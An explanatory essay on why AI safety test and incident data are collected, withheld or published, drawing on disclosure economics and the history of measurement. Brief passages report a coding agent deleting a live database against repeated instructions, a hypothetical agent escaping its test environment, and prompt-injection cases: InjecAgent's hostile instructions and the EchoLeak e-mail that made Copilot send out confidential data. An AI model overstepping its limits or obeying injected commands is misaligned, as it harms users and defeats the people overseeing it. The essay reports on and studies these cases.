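# What drives the collection of safety evaluation and incident data for AI systems

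## What the data are and who can make them

Evidence about whether artificial intelligence systems do harm comes mainly from tests and incident reports. In a test, a developer, government institute or academic group examines what a system does under given conditions. Incident reports describe events, such as a system wiping a company's files or a chatbot telling a student to die. Developers use this evidence to decide whether a model is ready for release, regulators use it to write and enforce rules, and insurers use it to price risk.

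The evidence is patchy. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 in three public databases. Of the 1,901 that could be matched to companies' securities filings, the companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2%. Whether a failure is recorded depends on which people or firms could see it, and on what they stood to gain or lose by recording it and telling others.

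### Tests and events

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an AI system can cause, or tends to cause, a specified harm. InjecAgent, for example, is a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a browser or e-mail account. Each case includes hostile instructions in material the agent reads while it works, and the tester counts how often the agent follows them.

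An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke a limit people had set for it. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a service for writing software, reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists this case among 487 compiled from public disclosures.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a permission check had blocked the Replit agent's delete command, the company would have kept its data and the event would have been a near miss. The categories overlap a little. An agent that escapes a sealed test environment but damages nothing has broken a limit, so the event counts as an incident, but it also came close to causing harm. Most safety events are probably near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from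 General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody has established that AI follows the same pattern, but if it does, most of the instructive events leave no victim with a reason to complain.

Incident counts from different sources rarely match, partly because people disagree about what counts as an incident. Wei and Heim would call the blocked delete command an incident, for example, because their definition covers near misses. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy countries, classify near misses as "AI hazards" instead. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies on volunteers, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident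 monitoring* (2026). Statutes, including California's, add further definitions.

Test results reach the public mostly through papers, leaderboards and release reports. A release report is the document that a developer publishes with a new model, giving test results and known limits. Developers usually call it a model card or system card. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 is an example. A first-party evaluation is a test that a developer runs or reports on its own model, like OpenAI's own tests in that document. A third-party evaluation is a test by someone other than the developer, like the tests that government institutes in Britain and the United States ran on o1 before its release.

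An evaluation is first-party if the tester made the model and third-party if someone else did, whatever kind of organisation the tester is. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) sorted 248 sources that appeared after models' release. In 20 of them, a company had reported results for its own models, which the paper counted as first-party, alongside results for other companies' models, which it counted as third-party.

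A third-party evaluator is not necessarily independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reserves the word "independent" for evaluators who can use their own judgement on methods and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. It also requires that they be able to repeat their tests and continue the work over time. An institute that borrows a model for two weeks on the developer's terms would be a third party, but well short of fully independent.

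### From an event to the public

Before the public learns of a harmful event, someone has to notice it, record it, pass the record on, and publish it. Test results go through the same steps, but someone must first decide to measure something. A different party can stop the data at each step.

A developer can prevent a test by not running it or by denying everyone else access to the model. Adan and colleagues point out that developers decide who gets access and in what form. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provided for outside tests of dangerous capabilities "when available and feasible" if OpenAI judged that a release warranted deeper testing. Noticing an incident depends largely on the person affected, who may not know that an AI system was involved. Dependence on a chatbot, or slow persuasion by one, rarely produces a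 discrete event that anyone could report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children.

**Recording.** Either the developer or a customer may control the logs, and therefore what is recorded. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic stored users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers an agreement under which the developer stored nothing by default. A business may have good privacy reasons for wanting this, but if harm comes to light months later, the record of the conversation that led to it may no longer exist.

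People who have a record may not know where to send it, or may be afraid to. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Employees hold back for fear of reprisal, even when reporting is anonymous. *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists three ways to report to an outside body: mandatory reporting by organisations under a legal duty, voluntary reporting under guidelines, and citizen reporting by the public and journalists.

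A report may also reach only its first recipient. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, which are weaknesses that may or may not have hurt anyone yet. It found that recipients do not by default share reports with other groups. Someone who discovers a flaw common to several companies' models therefore has to report it to each company, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields.

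A regulator, an institute or an editor can hold a record without publishing it. The European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to market surveillance authorities but not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. A record can also be published in part, as when Britain's AI Safety Institute tested four leading models in 2024 and published the findings without naming the models.

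In practice, the steps do not always happen one by one. A user can notice a problem in a chatbot's reply, record it and publish it within a minute by posting a screenshot, and databases that draw on news reports may then add the case. The chain is still useful for working out where to look when data are missing.

### Three published events, then six

Here is an invented example. Suppose that an AI product causes 100 harmful events in a year. People notice 60 of them, someone records 30, someone reports 10 to an outside body, and 3 appear in public. The published figure is the number of events multiplied by the share that survives each step:

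100 × 60% × 50% × 33% × 30% ≈ 3

The next year, 6 events become public. A reader who sees only the published figures would conclude that harm has doubled. Each row of the table after the first gives a different version of the second year that would produce the same 6 public events.

| What changed (all figures invented) | Harmful events | Noticed | Recorded | Reported | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
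| First year | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Harm doubled | 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 6 |
| People noticed everything, and recording improved slightly | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 6 |
| Staff recorded every event that people noticed | 100 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 6 |
| Two in three records went to an outside body, up from one in three | 100 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Editors published 60% of reports, up from 30% | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
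| Harm halved, while reporting and publishing both improved | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 6 |

The row on noticing also includes a small improvement in recording, because people already noticed 60 of the 100 events and perfect noticing alone would raise the published figure only to 5. In the last row, the published count has doubled even though harm has halved, because people have become more honest or more diligent.

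*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that so much AI harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents is likely to be a reasonable lower bound. That seems right for the level of harm, but a lower bound doesn't show the trend, since it can rise while actual harm falls.

In some fields, researchers can estimate what share of incidents gets reported. One study, cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the American aviation regulator's reporting systems. No such figure exists for failures of AI agents. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates. They warn that this overlap cannot be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed, because the sources were not a random sample.

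### Why a count is not a rate

Now suppose that every step in the invented example stayed the same and actual harm doubled, from 100 events to 200. The product might still have become safer. If people held 1 million conversations with it in the first year and 4 million in the second, harmful events fell from 100 per million conversations to 50. The number of conversations here is the exposure, which is the amount of use that an incident count is divided by to get a rate. For a car, the natural exposure is miles driven. For an agent, it might be tasks attempted, but the choice matters because one task can last a minute or a day.

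In Kumar and colleagues' records of generative systems that took some action, real harm followed in 8% of the cases involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. They decline to conclude that autonomy makes an agent about seven times as dangerous, because they have no figures on how many systems of each type are in use and because the records mix researchers' demonstrations with failures in ordinary use. Demonstrations almost never involve a real victim, while failures in ordinary use almost always do, so the share of harm in any group mostly reflects how many of each it contains. The result also depends on who publishes. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources, the overall share of harmful cases rose from 24% to 40%.

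### What only developers hold, and what outsiders can make

Developers usually have exposure figures that the public lacks. These figures are among the data that outsiders cannot produce themselves, however skilled they are. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of data that only AI companies can access: logs of users' interactions, internal reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used to fine-tune a model, and the results of internal evaluations. Outsiders also cannot test unreleased models unless the developer gives them access.

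Outsiders can lack the data they need to explain a failure. In June 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted e-mail make it send out confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could reconstruct what happened from public advisories, but they could not tell whether the model had misidentified the hidden commands as the user's own, or had identified them as foreign and followed them anyway. An investigator would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences to settle that. Only Microsoft, or someone it had given them to, could supply these.

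Outsiders can test any model they can query, interview people who say a system harmed them, read court files, and build catalogues from the news, all without the developer's permission. They can also have information that a developer lacks. For example, the maker of a voice-cloning tool may have a log of one short audio clip, while the victim's bank knows that the clip was used to take her savings.

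*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that outside evaluators have mostly tested models after the developer added safeguards. Such tests show what an ordinary customer can get out of a released model, but they show much less about what the model could do if somebody removed the safeguards.

Developers and outside testers could check each other's results where both can run the same test, but they seldom do. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 public test results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different test settings could explain many of these gaps, but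 readers can rarely check. In the cases that both sides had reported, developers had published none of the basic settings that the researchers looked for, and outside testers had published about a sixth.

The ability to make data explains part of the unevenness, and willingness explains the rest. Three kinds of incentive recur in decisions about whether to measure, record, share or publish. Commercial incentives are the money and time that testing and disclosure take, and the sales, investment or insurance terms they may bring. Regulatory and legal incentives are the duties to test or report, the penalties for failing to, and the chance that a written record will become evidence in a lawsuit. Reputational incentives are the effects of publishing or staying silent on one's standing with customers, employees, journalists and fellow researchers.

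## When a company gains from testing and telling

Commercial incentives could produce plenty of safety data without any law. Customers who care about safety will pay more for a safer product, so its maker has a reason to test it and publish the result. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, the same reasoning applies to every seller, down to the one with the worst product. AI developers do leave results unpublished, so at least one of those conditions must fail for them, and the remedy depends on which.

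### How silence turns into bad news

Suppose many companies sell the same kind of AI product, and each product has a safety quality v between 0 (worst) and 1 (safest), with every value equally likely. Each company has tested its product and knows v. Buyers don't know v, so they pay what they expect it to be on average. A company may publish its result or keep quiet, but it cannot lie.

If every company keeps quiet, buyers pay 0.5 for any of the products. A company whose product scores 0.9 can get 0.9 by publishing its score, so it does, and every other company above 0.5 publishes too. Buyers can now work out that the silent companies score between 0 and 0.5, so they pay only 0.25 for a silent company's product. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 then do better by publishing, which lowers the price of a silent company's product to 0.125, and so on until that price falls to zero. Economists call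 this process unraveling. The rounds need not happen one at a time, because a buyer who reasons through them will assume the worst about a silent company from the start.

The incentive to disclose quality is fairly obvious when many sellers compete, because good sellers want to stand apart from bad ones. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that even a monopolist has this incentive, which is relevant to new products that only one firm can make. His example is a seller of boxes that might hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty.

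*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. A developer with a hundred test results is in much the same position. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to report everything. But someone reading a release report usually can't tell how many tests the developer ran, and so can't detect missing results.

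Buyers also have to be able to check what the seller tells them. Anyone with scales can verify the weight a diamond seller states. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify, and whose real contribution to ulcer research might take a patient four years of medical school to understand. In AI safety, another tester can check a claim that a model followed 3% of the hostile instructions in a named test set, provided that the developer gives the settings, but nobody can check a claim that a model is the company's safest yet. Many published scores can be only partly checked because developers often leave out the settings.

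Grossman suggests warranties for qualities that are hard to describe. A car buyer cannot easily judge workmanship but can tell when the car breaks down, and has reason to suspect a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns. For a warranty to work with AI, the buyer and seller would have to agree on what counted as a breakdown and whether the model had caused it.

### When publishing costs something

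Publishing a test result takes staff time, and a detailed one may teach rivals something. Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of disclosure to the model, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, goes through the consequences. Call the cost c, and suppose that companies with a quality below some threshold t stay silent. Buyers then pay t/2 for a silent company's product, because that is the average quality between 0 and t. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so:

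t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

If publishing costs 0.1, every company with a quality below 0.2 stays silent. A company with a quality of 0.18 would get 0.08 by publishing (0.18 minus the cost of 0.1), but it gets 0.1 by staying silent. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company publishes.

The company at 0.18 is withholding results that show its product is safer than buyers assume. When publishing is expensive, a company's silence is therefore weak evidence of bad results, and making publication cheaper would lead developers to release some favorable ones. Standard forms and shared test software might lower the cost.

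Smith notes a common criticism of these models, that they assume disclosure costs a company the same amount whatever it has found. In practice, the harm that rivals can do depends on the news. Smith separates news that is good for the firm but neutral or bad for its competitors, such as a private innovation that lowers its costs, from news that is good for the whole industry, such as strong demand for a product they all sell. A firm that discloses the first kind gains with investors and loses nothing to rivals, so unraveling goes ahead. The second kind attracts rivals, so firms tend to withhold it. A developer's safety score could be either kind of news. A low rate of harmful answers might discourage a competitor, but a report detailed enough to convince experts might also show the competitor how to achieve the same rate.

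### When nobody knows whether the company tested

Suppose now that publishing is free again, but that some companies have never tested their products. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers keep quiet even about information whose release would not change the firm's future earnings, such as forecasts of annual earnings. In his model, they can do so because outsiders can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this explanation further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

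Let p be the probability that a company has tested its product. Two groups stay silent:

- Untested companies make up a share 1 − p of all companies, and their average quality is 0.5.
- Tested companies with results below the threshold t make up a share p·t, and their average quality is t/2.

Buyers pay the average quality of the two groups together. A company exactly at the threshold must get the same price whether it publishes or not, so this average has to equal t:

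[(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·t] = t

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives:

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

The threshold t is about 0.41 if half the companies have tested (p = 0.5) and about 0.24 if nine in ten have (p = 0.9). The table gives t for four values of p, along with the share of all companies that ends up in each position.

| Chance that a company has tested | Threshold t | Tested and published | Tested and stayed silent | Never tested |
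|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

The threshold falls as testing becomes more common because fewer of the silent companies are untested. Untested companies' products are worth 0.5 on average, which raises the price that a company with a bad result can get by staying silent. With fewer untested companies, that price drops, and companies with middling results do better by publishing.

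The share of companies hiding a result, however, barely changes when the chance of testing rises from 50% to 90%, going from 21% to 22%. Each tested company becomes less likely to hide its result, but many more companies have a result to hide. An outsider who counted only hidden results would see no progress, even though the share of companies publishing more than doubles.

An honest company that hasn't tested its product would like to prove it, because buyers value the product less when they suspect the company is hiding bad results, as other companies do. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that it can't, because a private auditor has no reliable way to establish that a test result does not exist. A government is more likely to succeed, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

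For AI, p probably varies a lot from one risk to another. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and costly general-purpose models, have published commitments to test new models for dangerous capabilities. Their customers have good reason to think p is close to 1 for those tests, and to be suspicious if a result is missing. Few outsiders know whether a developer has measured how often its chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it, so silence on that subject hurts the developer much less. Developers therefore also have a reason to be careful about what they promise to measure.

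Outside evidence can lead a company to publish results it had withheld. Jung and Kwon suggest that if investors learn of bad news independently, and managers then disclose that matters are less bad than feared, outsiders can infer that the managers had been withholding the information. The same thing happens in the worked example, where half the companies have tested. A company with a quality of 0.35 stays silent because the market values a silent company at 0.41. If an academic group then shows that the product cannot be better than 0.6, that value falls to about 0.25, and the company gains by publishing its 0.35. A third-party evaluation can therefore produce both the evaluator's own data and whatever the developer releases in response.

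### When buyers make too little of silence

Unraveling also requires buyers to draw a harsh conclusion when a company discloses nothing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a laboratory game to test whether people do this. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then took an action. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas the theory predicts that they would disclose nearly everything.

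The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to react mildly, and on average their expectations were accurate, so they were not withholding because they misunderstood the game. Receivers' stated beliefs also matched their actions, and showed that many of them were not suspicious enough of missing information. The problem arose when receivers lacked repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to be more suspicious if they keep finding out what was missing.

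Even a few trusting buyers noticeably change which companies stay silent. In the earlier market, where every company has tested and publishing is free, suppose that some buyers treat silence as no information and would pay 0.5 for a silent company's product. If the market price is the average of what all buyers would pay, companies below about 0.17 stay silent when a fifth of buyers are trusting in this way. When half are, companies below 0.33 stay silent.

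The experiment's simple game leaves out differences between customers. Large customers, such as a bank choosing an AI model for thousands of employees, can pay someone to notice what a release report omits and can ask for the missing result before they sign a contract. Ordinary users are more like the receivers in the experiment. They rarely get the feedback that might teach them to be suspicious of omissions, because a result that a developer withholds may never become public. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, argues that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For AI, that could mean a standard table of tests in every release report, with a blank beside each test that the developer did not run or did not report.

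### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

If companies hide bad results, a legislature could order them to publish whatever they know. But a company can comply and still have nothing to publish if it never runs the tests.

In the market where half the companies have tested, for example, a company that publishes nothing gets a price of 0.414 if there is no duty to disclose. A company that tests will publish any result above 0.414 and otherwise stay silent and get 0.414, so it gets 0.586 on average. Testing is therefore worth 0.172, and a company will do it if the test costs less than that. If the law requires publication and everyone obeys, a company that tests must publish good and bad results alike, and gets 0.5 on average. An untested company also gets 0.5, because buyers no longer suspect it of hiding anything. Testing then adds nothing to the price a company can expect, so no company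 will pay for it.

Polinsky and Shavell reach a less extreme result in a fuller model, where a company that knows how risky its product is can set a more profitable price. Testing therefore keeps some value for the company under a duty to disclose, though always less than without one. They find that either rule can be better for society, because a duty to disclose lets buyers see the bad results of companies that do test, while freedom to stay silent leads to more tests and so to more good results that buyers can act on. They could not find a simple condition for telling which effect is larger.

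Two features of their model make the case for silence look stronger than it probably is for AI. First, the people harmed in the model are the customers, who can buy more after good news and less after bad news. Someone scammed with a cloned voice never bought the cloning tool, so she gains nothing when its buyers get more good news. Second, companies in the model cannot use test results to make the product safer. AI developers test partly to find faults they can fix before release, and they would still have that reason to test if they had to publish the results.

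Economists also disagree about whether less testing would be a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that sellers who are free to keep quiet spend too much on acquiring information, so a duty to disclose is desirable for them. Spending to uncover a fact that nobody can use to make the product more valuable only moves money between buyer and seller. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure is no longer optimal if owners know more than buyers even before investigating. Developers fit that description, since their staff have usually worked with a model for months before any formal safety test. Polinsky and Shavell add in a footnote that if firms start out with different beliefs about their own risks, buyers should take a decision not to test as a bad sign. That restores some of the pressure to test, but only if buyers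 can tell that the firm chose not to test.

The usual answer to deliberate ignorance is to require companies to test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this would work if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but their examples show how far real rules fall short. American manufacturers must test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not for longer, and need not test whether the smoke is poisonous.

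A rule for AI would have the same difficulty, but worse. A regulator can require a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but it can't easily specify a test for a harm that nobody has thought of, and last year's test may be too easy for this year's model. A company could also comply with little effort, since a tester who stops early can miss the model's most dangerous abilities and report a reassuring result. A regulator would therefore have to specify how hard testers must try, or send its own testers.

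Heavier penalties for silence may not solve the problem either. Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models a seller who must pay damages to buyers for withholding an estimate of an asset's value that he had before the sale. He discloses less often as the damages or his chance of being caught increases, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent seller's asset, which makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the government rather than to buyers would not have that particular effect.

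Whether a company gains from silence also depends on the rule on liability for the harm itself. Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it took too little care. Polinsky and Shavell find that companies would then take proper care and escape liability, so buyers would still bear the risk and the problem of silence would remain. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the test result, so in the basic model it makes no difference whether the law requires disclosure. The company still wants to know the risk, because it will pay for the harm. If customers can reduce the harm by taking precautions, the company also has a reason to publish bad news so that they do. All of this depends on victims being able to show that the product harmed them, which is often hard with AI.

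### One result, several audiences

Unraveling happens only if everyone agrees on which results are good. Suppose a developer finds that its model can break into 60% of a set of test networks. A security firm that wants to probe its clients' defences would see a strong product, while a regulator might see a threat to hospitals. If someone later used the model to attack a company, that company's lawyers could cite the result as proof that the developer knew of the danger. Rivals would learn that such a model is possible. To decide whether to publish, the developer needs to know not only the score but also who will read it and what they might do.

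Economists have studied simpler versions of this conflict, usually with investors as one audience and competitors as the other. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which another party can hurt the company, and is more likely to do so the better the company's news is. In some outcomes of the model, the company publishes only moderate results and withholds the worst and the best. A developer in that position might report that its AI system is useful for security work but leave out the system's most impressive attacks.

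In another 1990 model that Smith covers, by Darrough and Stoughton, the company fears that a competitor will enter its market. If the competitor will probably enter whatever the company publishes, the company has nothing to protect and discloses to please investors. If the competitor is undecided, the company may withhold some or all of its information. By analogy, a developer that is sure it will be investigated has less reason to hide results from the regulator than one that still hopes to avoid attention.

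Developers can ease the conflict by telling different audiences different things. They can show a large customer the full results under a confidentiality agreement, brief a government institute in private, and give the public a summary. Each audience may then be reasonably well informed, but outside researchers have little data to work with, and nobody can easily check whether the accounts agree. This approach works less well against lawsuits, because a court can order a company to hand over unpublished results. A developer that worries mainly about lawsuits therefore gains more from not running a test than from keeping the result secret, so the fear of lawsuits can discourage testing even where no law requires disclosure.

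Companies publish bad news more often than these models predict. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who fitted voluntary disclosure models to managers' forecasts and found that the models could not explain how often managers forecast bad news. In the standard models, managers care only about today's share price. Smith suggests that managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear that investors will sue them if bad news comes out late. A developer that expects an outside researcher to publish a flaw soon has similar reasons to publish it first.

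## Why institutions produce elaborate data: history and sociology of measurement

In the economic models, a company decides whether to run a test and whether to publish the result. The models don't explain why some institutions keep elaborate data, meaning detailed, standardised records that are maintained over time and go beyond what any immediate decision needs. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, uses a points system to price a day of outdoor recreation, and Babylonian scribes recorded the price of mustard alongside the position of Jupiter for about six centuries. Historians and sociologists have studied who wanted records like these and what people did differently once the records existed.

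### Numbers as a defence against distrust

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict numerical rules when powerful outsiders distrust their judgement. If anyone who follows a rule gets the same answer, critics find it harder to accuse an official of favouring friends. Trusted officials have less use for such rules and may resent them.

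Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, a military body that also builds dams, levees and waterways for civilians. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority alone, so it had little need to standardise its methods. Around 1940, utility companies and railroads began to challenge the figures. Both had money at stake, since a public dam can sell electricity and a new waterway can take freight from a railroad.

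By then the Corps also had to satisfy the Flood Control Act of 1936, which let the federal government pay for flood control if the benefits "to whomsoever they accrue" exceeded the estimated costs. Porter described the act as a heroic attempt by Congress to "control its own bad habits" (quoted in the National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning*, 2004). But the act did not specify which benefits counted or how to price them.

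Federal agencies answered those questions in ways that suited themselves. *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a long fight between the Corps, which was responsible for flood control, and the Bureau of Reclamation, which handled irrigation. Each had its own cost-benefit analyses, and rival groups of small and large farmers exploited them. In 1946 the agencies appointed a subcommittee to agree on common rules. The subcommittee's rules appeared in the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950). More federal guidance followed in 1952, 1962, 1973 and 1983. By 2002, the Corps valued a day of general recreation at between $2.90 and $8.69, and analysts chose a figure in that range by assigning points for the quality of the experience.

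Detailed rules still left room for choices that could decide a project's fate. The Corps calculated a waterway's benefit by multiplying the freight it would carry by the saving per ton. An article on waterway criteria in *Resources* explains that measuring the saving by carriers' prices instead of their costs distorted the result. If a railroad charges $5 to move a ton that costs it $3, and a barge line charges $2.50 for a ton that costs it $2, the saving is $2.50 by price but only $1 by cost. At a million tons a year, a waterway that costs $2 million a year would be justified by the price measure but not by the cost measure. Such choices mattered enough that in 1966 sixteen members of Congress wrote to President Johnson about the Corps' standards, according to documents at the Eno Center for Transportation.

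Porter contrasts the Corps with the French state engineers of the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, who built roads, bridges and canals. The French engineers also calculated, and some wrote important work on the economics of public works, but their prestige let them leave more of the final decision to expert judgement. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* similarly describes American technical experts as less insulated from challenge by politicians and other agencies than experts in France or Britain. Porter also discusses Victorian actuaries, who fought off standard accounting rules after scandals in the insurance industry. They asked the government to rely on their skill, and argued that too much openness would alarm the public.

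The dates fit Porter's explanation only roughly. The National Research Council found that the Corps began standardising its routine economic procedures in the 1920s, when growing budgets created pressure for accountability. The amount of public money probably started the process, and organised opponents then made the rules much stricter. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust*, adds that engineers practised this kind of analysis before economists joined them, which counts against the idea that agencies simply borrowed a better method from academic research.

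The numbers did not always bring agreement either. According to the Cato Institute, cost-benefit analysis has contributed to a deadlock over flood control in Washington state's Chehalis Basin. The method also favoured effects that had an accepted price. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2022) acknowledges that its use of the method has contributed to undervaluing the environmental and social benefits of water projects.

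### Six centuries of records, with a disputed purpose

Distrust is a poor explanation for the Babylonian astronomical diaries, one of the longest series of observations in history. Scribes recorded the sky day by day on clay tablets. The oldest surviving diary dates from 652/651 BC and the latest from 61/60 BC, according to *Astronomical Diaries*, a page on the ancient history website Livius. A complete diary covered six months and recorded the positions of the moon and planets, eclipses, the weather, the level of the Euphrates, political events, and the prices of goods such as barley, dates and wool.

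The tablet for September 331 BC records a lunar eclipse on the 13th day of the month, clouds on the 14th and a meteor on the 15th. It also records how much mustard a shekel of silver would buy and that Alexander the Great defeated the Persian king Darius III. Scribes noted when clouds hid the sky, and sometimes wrote "I did not watch". These notes let a reader tell whether there was no eclipse on a given night or nobody observed the sky, which a bare list of events would not show.

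Historians disagree about why the scribes did all this. One explanation is that they were looking for omens. Babylonian scholars believed that the gods sent warnings through the sky, and they had long lists of what each sign meant. An eclipse in a certain month might foretell the king's death. The court could respond by sacrificing to the gods, or by putting a substitute on the throne for a few days and then killing him. A king who believed this had good reason to pay for careful observation.

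Graßhoff (2012), in *Globalization of Ancient Knowledge*, argues that the scholars were looking for regularities and saw no difference in method between reading omens and studying causes. He points out that the weather depends on the seasons, the harvest depends on the weather, and the fortunes of the state depended on the harvest. On this view, prices and river levels belong in the same record as the stars. He also describes the work behind the tablets, in which several observers watched from different places and others collected their reports into monthly summaries and probably compared them. Scholars had to use each term the same way for centuries so that they could compare old entries with new ones.

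For the opposing view, Graßhoff quotes the historian Ulla Koch-Westenholz, who holds that observation played only a minor part in Babylonian divination. The omen lists include impossible events, such as a lunar eclipse on the 20th day of a month. Babylonian months began with the new crescent moon, so a lunar eclipse could happen only near the middle of the month. This is good evidence that scribes didn't compile the lists by recording what they saw, but it doesn't explain why other scribes kept the diaries.

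Babylonian astronomers also used old observations for prediction. Saturn returns to nearly the same position on nearly the same date after 59 years, so a scribe could forecast its movements from a tablet 59 years old. Few people could have built up that record in one career. Livius reports that Babylonian chroniclers drew on the diaries' political entries to write history.

These explanations are hard to separate, because a court that feared eclipses would also want to predict them. Why the Babylonians did this work is a separate question from whether it was scientific. Steele (2025), in *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science*, reports that specialists all regard Babylonian astronomy as science, while some non-specialists call science a uniquely Greek invention. According to Steele, much of the dispute is about whether the Babylonians had theories.

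Modern researchers use the scribes' records in ways the scribes could not have planned. The astronomers Richard Stephenson and Leslie Morrison used ancient eclipse records, many of them Babylonian, to estimate how the earth's rotation has slowed. Historians use the recorded prices to study the cost of war. Livius notes that prices were low in the summer of 333 BC and very high in the spring of 323, although large armies were in Babylon both times. These uses are possible because the scribes kept recording in one format, even when Alexander's empire replaced the Persian one.

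### Who needed accurate missiles

An institution may also pay for a measurement because its plans depend on the thing measured. For *Inventing Accuracy*, a study of how American nuclear missiles became so accurate, MacKenzie (1990) interviewed 140 people, including guidance engineers, military officers and former defence secretaries. He argues that accuracy improved because the air force and navy moved from missiles that could destroy cities to missiles that could destroy protected military targets, which needed far more accuracy, and not simply because technology advances.

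The arithmetic of targeting shows why. Engineers describe accuracy by the "circular error probable" (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads would land. If an explosion destroys the target from any distance up to R, the chance that one warhead succeeds is:

1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

With invented figures, suppose that R is 200 metres for an underground missile silo and 5,000 metres for a city.

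| CEP | Chance of destroying the silo | Chance of destroying the city |
|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 16% | almost 100% |
| 200 metres | 50% | almost 100% |
| 100 metres | 94% | almost 100% |

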